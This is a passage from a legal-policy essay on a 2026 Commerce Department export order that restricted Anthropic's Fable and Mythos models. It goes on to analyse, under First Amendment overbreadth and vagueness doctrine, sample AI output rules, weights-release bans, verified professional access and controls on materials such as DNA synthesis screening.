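On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. Under its terms, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

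Fable stayed off, so Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This order is understandable because the government knew who would be using Mythos, whereas the safety of Fable, which was open to everyone, depended on the filters that were in dispute.

On the same day, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI said it did so at the government's request. This informal request led to much the same access rule as the formal order to the other company.

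Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and both models were available again the next day, though Mythos only to approved organisations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what the company did in return. It trained a new filter to block the behaviour that Amazon had reported, though the filter causes more false alarms in routine programming. It also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report significant safeguard failures quickly, and contribute staff and computing power to joint research.

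Anthropic calls these promises commitments. Some of them continue work that began before the order, and they are not licence terms with a stated penalty. Lutnick's second letter does, however, mention a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", and he reserved the right to adjust the licence requirement if circumstances changed. In practice, he may respond to a broken promise by sending another letter that changes the requirement.

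Anthropic has also begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of safeguard failures. One criterion is how much more a failure lets an attacker do than existing tools already allow. An agreed assessment on that criterion would have settled much of the factual dispute in June.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government in Washington, D.C., on June 23, asking a judge to vacate the order. The American company, which has employees in Canada, said that Fable 5 was integral to its platform. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports its claim that the order exceeded the 2018 act. Legion also relied on a provision of a separate emergency-powers statut​e that bars the government from controlling "informational materials".

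No ruling had been reported as of early December. The court may well dismiss the case as moot, since the order is no longer in force. Even if the order had lasted, Legion would probably have had to show that Lutnick clearly exceeded his powers or violated the Constitution, because the 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies.

### Whether using a model releases it

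The central legal question is whether Anthropic exports Fable when a foreign national uses it. The user sends text to a server and gets text back, but never receives the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review considers it a stretch to call this a release of the model's technology, and BIS's treatment of ordinary software supports that view.

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software on a remote server is not an export if the provider transfers no source code or technology. Companies have long relied on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026. Using Fable looks very much like using any other cloud program.

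BIS also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule. Giving a foreign engineer in Texas a working copy of a program is therefore not a deemed export, although giving them the source code might be. Fable's users get less than that engineer because they receive no copy. This comparison applies only to users in the United States, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. For users in other countries, the opinions on cloud computing matter more.

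Commerce's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted its models' abilities by systematically questioning them. Commerce could argue that if a rival can rebuild much of a model from its answers, supplying the answers amounts to supplying the model.

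Harvard Law Review answers that an engineer can likewise reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the regulations do not treat that possibility as a release. Distillation also produces a different model that has only some of the original's abilities. The risk of distillation might justify restricting bulk use by rival developers, but it is a poor reason to stop one of Legion's Canadian employees from asking Fable about a contract.

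The table compares these cases on the assumption that the EAR control the item for the person's country.

| What a foreign person gets | In the United States | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Deemed export | Export |
| Object code | Not a deemed export | Export |
| Use of ordinary software on a remote server | Not an export, according to BIS's opinions | Not an export, according to BIS's opinions |
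| Model weights | Probably a deemed export | Export |
| An answer containing controlled technology | Deemed export, if Khawam and Schnabel are right | Export, if Khawam and Schnabel are right |
| Use of a model, whatever it answers | Disputed | Disputed |

Rozenshtein suggests that Commerce could instead base the order on the models' answers. If an answer contains information needed to develop or use controlled hacking tools, the answer is technology, and the company plainly releases it to the user. But Lutnick's letter named two models, not a type of answer, and it didn't identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone develop. Most of what people ask Fable has nothing to do with such items, so Commerce would have to argue that it needed to ban all foreign use because Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block the few answers that contain controlled information. Whether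 the order was lawful would then depend on how serious the safeguard failure was, which the two sides disputed.

Anthropic might also have argued that the EAR don't cover Fable, because they exclude software that a company has disseminated widely. Harvard Law Review calls this argument plausible. It is hard to reconcile with the argument about release, though, because if users never receive the model, Anthropic hasn't disseminated it to them, however many there are.

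Under the regulations as they stood in June, the argument that remote use is not a release looks stronger than the argument that it is. But judges often defer to the executive branch on national security, and no court has decided the question for an AI model.

### The Remote Access Security Act and the November rule

Five months before the order, the House had voted to give Commerce much of the power that Lutnick later claimed. It passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, was mainly concerned about Chinese companies that can't buy advanced American chips but can rent time on them through the cloud.

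The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* is much broader than that. It would let Commerce regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's physical location, if the Secretary first determined that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. This definition would cover the French student in Boston if Fable's servers were elsewhere. The bill would largely settle the dispute over "release", but Commerce would still have to show that the model is an item under its jurisdiction. The bill doesn't limit the power to hostile countries or say how dangerous an item has to be. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations but would not need their approval.

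Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks this power under current law. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes legislates just to remove doubt. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a companion bill in December 2025. By mid-November 2026, the House bill had not become law.

BIS then dealt with rented chips in another way, through a rule that took effect on November 19. The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that they will go into data centres that provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equal to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule still regulates a shipment of goods, but the licence requirement depends on who will use them remotely, so BIS did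 not have to classify remote use as an export. There is no equivalent for a company that runs a closed model on its own servers, because it ships nothing to the user.

BIS (2026) announced the rule as a measure on chips and servers and did not extend the new control to AI models. It also removed 4E091, the control list's only entry for model weights, which are the part of a model that export law fits best.

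Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish the technical characteristics of the models that concern it under 0Y521, a temporary classification for newly controlled items. Developers could then tell before a release whether they needed a licence, and the same test would apply to Anthropic and its competitors. BIS would still have to choose whether to define those models by training compute or by tested hacking ability.

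## Overbreadth: how much lawful use each rule sweeps in

When Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos in June 2026, it cut off people translating contracts along with anyone planning to break into a network. Most people would call an order with that effect too broad. American courts use "overbroad" more narrowly, counting only the protected speech a law forbids. The difference matters because a court can strike down an entire overbroad law, including the parts that would prevent poisonings.

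### How courts compare lawful and unlawful applications

A person whom a state may lawfully punish usually can't avoid punishment by arguing that the same law would be unconstitutional if applied to someone else. Courts make an exception for overbreadth because a sweeping law may deter other people from lawful speech, and those people may never sue.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Broadrick v. Oklahoma* (1973) limits the exception. Oklahoma had charged three state employees with campaigning among their co-workers for their boss's re-election. The employees admitted that the state could forbid this, but pointed out that officials also read the law as banning political buttons and bumper stickers. Five justices upheld the law, holding that, particularly where a law regulates conduct as well as speech, its overbreadth must be "real, but substantial as well" compared with its legitimate reach. If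 Oklahoma punished someone over a button, a court could deal with that case then.

In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), eight Supreme Court justices struck down a 1999 law as substantially overbroad. Congress had passed it mainly to stop "crush videos", which show people killing small animals for viewers' sexual gratification. But the law covered commercial images of anyone intentionally wounding or killing a living animal, if the act was illegal where someone made, sold or possessed the images. Hunting is illegal in Washington, D.C., so the law applied to any hunting magazine on sale there. According to estimates before the Court, annual sales were $135 million for hunting magazines and $1 million for crush videos.

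The law had an exception for material with serious scientific, educational, artistic or similar value. This did not save it, because most hunting videos are just entertainment, which the First Amendment also protects. The government's promise to prosecute only extreme cruelty did not save it either. When President Clinton signed the law, he said his administration would apply it only to videos designed to appeal to a sexual interest, but prosecutors later used it against Robert Stevens, who sold videos of dogfights. An AI law that forbids too much and relies on a "legitimate research" exception, or on prosecutors' restraint, has the same weakness. Congress passed a narrower law on crush videos later in 2010.

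The Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on encouraging illegal immigration in *United States v. Hansen* (2023), though the ban also looked broad. Helaman Hansen had taken nearly $2 million from more than 450 noncitizens for "adult adoptions" that he falsely said would make them citizens. He was convicted under the ban, which he argued would also cover a minister who welcomed undocumented people into a congregation. The Court limited the ban to people who intend a specific violation, then weighed its constitutional applications against its unconstitutional ones. Typical prosecutions involved smuggling and forged documents. Hansen could not identify a prosecution for protected speech in the law's 70 years. The Court said that unconstitutional applications must be "realistic, not fanciful", and that courts should strike down a whole law only if the ratio of unconstitutional to constitutional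 applications is lopsided. Justice Clarence Thomas would reconsider the overbreadth doctrine altogether.

The justices could read intent into the law in *Hansen* because "encourage" and "induce" have an old technical meaning in criminal law. The words in *Stevens*, "wounded" and "killed", have no such meaning, and neither does "explain". A legislature that wants an AI law to depend on intent should therefore write that requirement into the text.

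A company that challenges a whole law also has to show how the law applies to everything it covers. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the lower courts had mainly considered Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. The Supreme Court told them to find out whether the Florida and Texas laws also covered services such as Gmail's filtering, Etsy's customer reviews and Uber. They then had to decide which applications were unconstitutional and compare those with the rest. An AI company is well placed to make this comparison because it can sample its own conversations and count the answers a rule would forbid.

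A company that challenges an output rule as overbroad should not count the harmless answers its filters block by mistake, because the rule permits those answers. This holds even though false alarms can greatly outnumber correct ones. The mistakes support a different argument, that the threat of liability makes companies censor themselves, which the Supreme Court accepted for booksellers in *Smith v. California*.

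### Vagueness

A vague law fails to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or sets so few standards that officials can enforce it as they like. The objection to vagueness comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process, not the First Amendment, so it can apply to laws that have nothing to do with speech. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the Ninth Circuit had called the ban on "training" terrorist groups vague partly because it covered protected speech. The Supreme Court replied that this confused vagueness with overbreadth, because a clear law can still forbid protected speech.

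An AI company could therefore challenge an unclear output rule even if Salib is right that a model's answers are not protected speech. It could not argue overbreadth, and courts might apply a milder vagueness test than they use for laws that burden speech, but the state would still have to give fair notice. The company would also have to show that the rule was unclear about its own model's outputs. If its model had given someone instructions for a nerve agent, it could not challenge the rule because the word "dangerous" might or might not cover bleach.

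Officials can reduce vagueness by answering questions in advance. The majority in *Broadrick* thought it significant that Oklahoma's personnel board would tell employees whether a planned activity was legal. An AI regulator could likewise say whether a doubtful kind of answer is legal. Asking would have to be optional, though, because requiring approval before a model may discuss a subject would amount to licensing speech.

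### Three sample rules

Suppose a state is considering three short rules:

- **Substance rule:** No model may explain how to make a dangerous substance.
- **Stated-purpose rule:** No model may knowingly give a user who has stated a harmful purpose expert help that is not publicly available.
- **Weights rule:** No one may release the weights of a model that tests show gives substantial weapons uplift.

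A court can't punish a model, so in practice the substance and stated-purpose rules would bind the company that runs it. The rules would affect lawful users in very different ways.

| Lawful use | Substance rule | Stated-purpose rule | Weights rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Forbids many chemistry lessons | Little effect | Students can't study or alter their own copy |
| Safety | Forbids explaining how household products can produce a toxic gas | Little effect | Safety researchers can't examine the model directly |
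| Medicine | Forbids explaining how to prepare some toxic drugs | Little effect | A hospital can't run the model on its own machines to protect patients' data |
| Journalism | Forbids explaining how an attacker made a poison | A quoted threat may look like the reporter's own plan | A reporter can't keep confidential files away from a company's servers |
| Fiction | Forbids some details of a poisoning plot | A character's plan may look like the author's | A writer can't adapt a private copy |
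| Defensive security | No effect, since software isn't a substance | An authorised test may sound like an attack | Defenders can't run the model inside an isolated network |

The substance rule is the easiest to strike down if answers are protected speech. Bleach, petrol and alcohol are all dangerous, so the rule is vague about where it stops, and on most readings it covers much of a chemistry course. Students and cleaners ask such questions far more often than poisoners do, so the ratio of lawful to unlawful use resembles that of hunting magazines to crush videos. A list of substances would fix the vagueness but might not fix the overbreadth, because a chemical such as chlorine can be used both as a weapon and to make water safe. A rule that listed only nerve agents and a few pathogens would have a much better chance of being upheld.

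The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) makes it harder for the state to reply that helping someone make a chemical is conduct, whatever form the help takes. Colorado had banned conversion therapy for minors, which aims to change a patient's sexual orientation or gender identity, and Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor, challenged the ban as it applied to conversation alone. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conversion Therapy Bans, as Applied to Talk Therapy, Regulate Speech* (2026) quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch as explaining that a rule based on the content of speech doesn't escape rigorous review "just because it mostly regulates non-expressive conduct". According to SCOTUSblog, the Court voted 8–1 to send the case back for strict scrutiny and strongly hinted that the ban would fail as applied to Chiles.

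*Chiles* doesn't settle how courts would treat an AI rule. The speaker in that case was a human counsellor, so the Court didn't have to decide whether a machine's advice is anyone's speech. Colorado's law also took a side in a dispute, whereas the substance rule doesn't favour any opinion about chemistry. Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court’s Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026) reports that Justices Elena Kagan and Sonia Sotomayor, who joined the majority, wrote separately that a more viewpoint-neutral law might present a tougher question.

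The stated-purpose rule covers far fewer conversations, since few people who ask about chemistry say they want to hurt someone. But "harmful purpose" is too broad. A campaign worker might ask a model to analyse a rival's voting record to end the rival's career. That purpose is harmful to the rival, and the analysis may be expert work that nobody has published, yet the First Amendment plainly protects this kind of politics. Replacing "harmful purpose" with "a purpose of killing or seriously injuring people" would exclude most such cases.

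"Expert help" is easier to define. The terrorism law in *Humanitarian Law Project* defines expert advice as advice drawing on "scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge", and training as teaching a specific skill rather than general knowledge. The Court found these definitions clear enough to apply to a group that wanted to teach Kurdish militants how to petition the United Nations. It declined to decide harder cases, such as a geography course. A similar definition would allow a general lecture on toxins but prohibit correcting a particular user's failed attempt to make one.

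With those changes, the stated-purpose rule would be close to the ban the Court upheld in *Hansen*. One difference is that *Hansen* concerned people who intend to help bring about a crime, while this rule requires only that the company know what it is doing. A court might therefore decide that the exception for speech integral to criminal conduct doesn't apply. The rule would then face strict scrutiny, but it could well pass, because it restricts only help to people who have said they want to hurt others.

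How broad the weights rule looks depends on whether a court counts releases or the answers people would have received from the withheld models. If it counts releases, almost every application serves the state's purpose, because the rule applies only to models that tests have shown to be dangerous. If it counts answers, nearly all of them concern ordinary matters, and the rule looks much worse than the one in *Stevens*. *Broadrick* supports counting releases, because the overbreadth doctrine weakens as a law's target moves from speech toward conduct. *Chiles* gives the challenger some support for counting answers, at least where the state fears what people will learn from them.

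Mark and Scher doubt that the First Amendment protects model weights, but they think it probably does protect text that people use models to create. On that view, a court would have to decide how much being unable to download a model interferes with users' own speech. It would interfere little with a novelist who can use the same model through a company's servers, and more with a journalist who can't risk exposing a source by doing so.

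The weights rule also needs a clearer test. "Substantial uplift" could mean more help than a search engine gives, or more than the best model already available gives. The function-based standard that Judge Krause accepted for gun files in *Defense Distributed* would be harder to apply to a model's effect on novices. A legislature should specify the baseline for comparison, the kind of user, and how large an effect triggers the ban. Otherwise two competent laboratories could test the same model and disagree about whether releasing it was a crime.

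The table below shows the likely results under each of the five views of a model's answers. The last column assumes that a ban on releasing weights burdens whatever rights people have in those answers, an assumption a court might reject.

| View of the answers | Substance rule | Stated-purpose rule, limited to violence | Weights rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information that users may receive | Strict scrutiny; probably invalid | Strict scrutiny, unless the crime exception applies; probably valid | Strict or intermediate scrutiny; uncertain |
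| The company's editorial product | Strict scrutiny; probably invalid | Strict scrutiny, unless the crime exception applies; probably valid | Strict or intermediate scrutiny; uncertain |
| A tool for the user's speech | Intermediate scrutiny at least; probably invalid | Intermediate scrutiny; valid | Intermediate scrutiny; uncertain |
| Speech from a source without rights | Legitimate interest; valid unless too vague | Valid | Valid unless too vague |
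| Not speech | Rational basis; valid unless too vague | Valid | Valid unless too vague |

The substance rule probably fails even the intermediate test because it burdens much more speech than the state needs to. A court could uphold or strike down the weights rule under that test, and would be more likely to uphold it if the state could show that weaker measures had failed.

### What narrowing costs

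The limits that make the stated-purpose rule defensible also make it easy to avoid. Suppose 100 people a day ask a model for serious help with a weapon, and five of them admit why they want it. The rule covers at most those five conversations, and the same five people can avoid it next time by not stating their purpose. Some attackers are careless or boastful enough to explain themselves, so the rule has some use, but it offers little protection against careful ones.

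The exclusion for publicly available help protects a company whose model repeats what is in a library book, but it is as hard to apply as the similar exclusions in SB 1047 and SB 53, and a filter would have to apply it within seconds. A cautious company would ignore the exclusion and block public facts as well, while a less cautious one would treat it as a defence and let doubtful answers through.

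A prosecutor would also have to prove that the company acted "knowingly", although probably no employee read the conversation. The legislature could avoid the need for this proof by regulating the company's precautions instead of each answer. It could require reasonable measures to detect users who announce violent plans, and penalise a company that had none. But officials would still have to decide what the monitoring software should look for.

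Salib wants safety rules to target dangerous outputs "directly and broadly", while Barthold thinks the First Amendment lets states act only in narrow areas. The substance rule as written is a poor compromise between them, because much of its breadth adds no safety. Forbidding a model to explain how distilleries make whisky, for example, would not prevent a chemical attack. The harder choice is whether to forbid answers about real weapons that would be useful to both toxicologists and poisoners, since a ban would hinder toxicologists every day to prevent answers that would sometimes help a poisoner.

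Under the weights rule, officials don't have to judge users' purposes or read their conversations. Once the tests are finished, they need to know only whether someone released the file. But people lose a general-purpose tool because of one thing it can do. A hospital that wants the model for summarising patient records can't get an exception, because its copy would have the same abilities as anyone else's.

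The weights rule also takes effect only after the developer has paid for training. Under the approval system that Mark and Scher examine, a developer would have to make its case for safety before development began. They compare it to the staged approval of new drugs, which includes monitoring after a drug goes on sale. Such a system could spare a developer from building a model it can't release, but it would extend government control to many models that turn out to be harmless.

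### Verified access for professionals

A legislature could instead let qualified people receive answers that the general public cannot. This would restore some of the uses that the substance rule forbids and help the state argue that it had chosen a less restrictive means. Companies already do something similar voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, gives approved organisations access to Mythos. Commerce briefly gave a list of approved organisations legal force in June 2026, but neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires companies to verify professionals.

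In the United States, people who work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins must already pass an FBI security risk assessment, and their laboratories must register. An AI company could rely on these checks to give those people fuller answers about the same pathogens, instead of judging their credentials itself. This would serve established laboratories well, but it would not help a chemistry teacher, a graduate student waiting for clearance, or a novelist, whose work requires no government license.

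Verification shows who a person is and where they work, which is only indirect evidence of what they intend. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was the kind of person a verification system would approve. Verification would still reduce the number of people who could get the most hazardous help, and a company could keep records of what approved users asked.

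Users' right to receive information could limit a law that requires checking their credentials. Requiring credentials to read about toxins would deter many more readers than the postcard requirement that the Supreme Court struck down in *Lamont*. Barthold also cites *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media, even though the state had serious grounds for concern. *Paxton* is more helpful to the state because it upheld age checks, but the power to protect children doesn't allow the state to keep information about chemistry from adults who don't work in a laboratory.

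The constitutional risk is therefore lower if the checks apply only to a short list of extremely hazardous kinds of help and leave general science open to everyone. It is lower still if companies adopt the checks by choice, since the First Amendment doesn't restrict private companies. But voluntary checks protect the public only as long as companies maintain them.

### Controls on materials

A legislature can also leave a model's answers unrestricted and make the weapon harder to build. Many biologists order custom synthetic DNA from manufacturers. Before filling an order, a manufacturer can compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and check whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. With this screening, a student can still ask a model anything about virology without being able to buy the DNA to build a dangerous virus.

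In the United States, this screening has depended more on guidance and funding conditions than on a general legal duty. The Department of Health and Human Services published voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. A 2024 White House framework required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework, and in July his administration's AI Action Plan called for enforceable screening requirements at federally funded institutions. At the end of 2025, no federal statute required every seller to screen. Britain's 2024 guidance is also voluntary.

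A seller that declines to screen can undercut its competitors and attract the customers they reject, which is a good argument for requiring every seller to screen. The burden on lawful users would be modest compared with the substance rule's. Most orders have nothing to do with dangerous pathogens, and a scientist whose order raises concern can explain it to a person instead of losing access to a subject.

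Federal law is also uneven on explosives. It requires a licence or permit to buy them, but many of the chemicals used to make them are sold as ordinary goods. In 2007 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to regulate sales of ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser used in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The department proposed a rule in 2011 but had not finished it more than a decade later. Congress also let the federal security programme for high-risk chemical plants expire in July 2023.

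Since February 2021, the European Union has barred members of the public from buying certain explosives precursors above set concentrations, although member states may issue licences for some of them. Sellers must also report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Great Britain requires members of the public to hold a licence for similar chemicals. These rules inconvenience some gardeners and hobbyists. An American version could burden many innocent buyers without being overbroad in the legal sense, because it would restrict goods rather than speech.

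Controls on materials prevent some physical attacks but not all, since some poisons come from common products and controlled materials can be stolen. The controls prevent almost no computer attacks, because an attacker needs a computer and an internet connection, which no government can reserve for approved buyers. Verified access is more useful in computer security, because a company can often confirm that an organisation operates the network it wants to test.

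This difference affects how well a state could defend an output rule under strict scrutiny. If a state banned answers about explosives but left the ingredients on open sale, it would have to explain why it restricted information before ingredients. If it instead banned models from writing working malware for people who say they plan an attack, it could reply that there are no materials to control.
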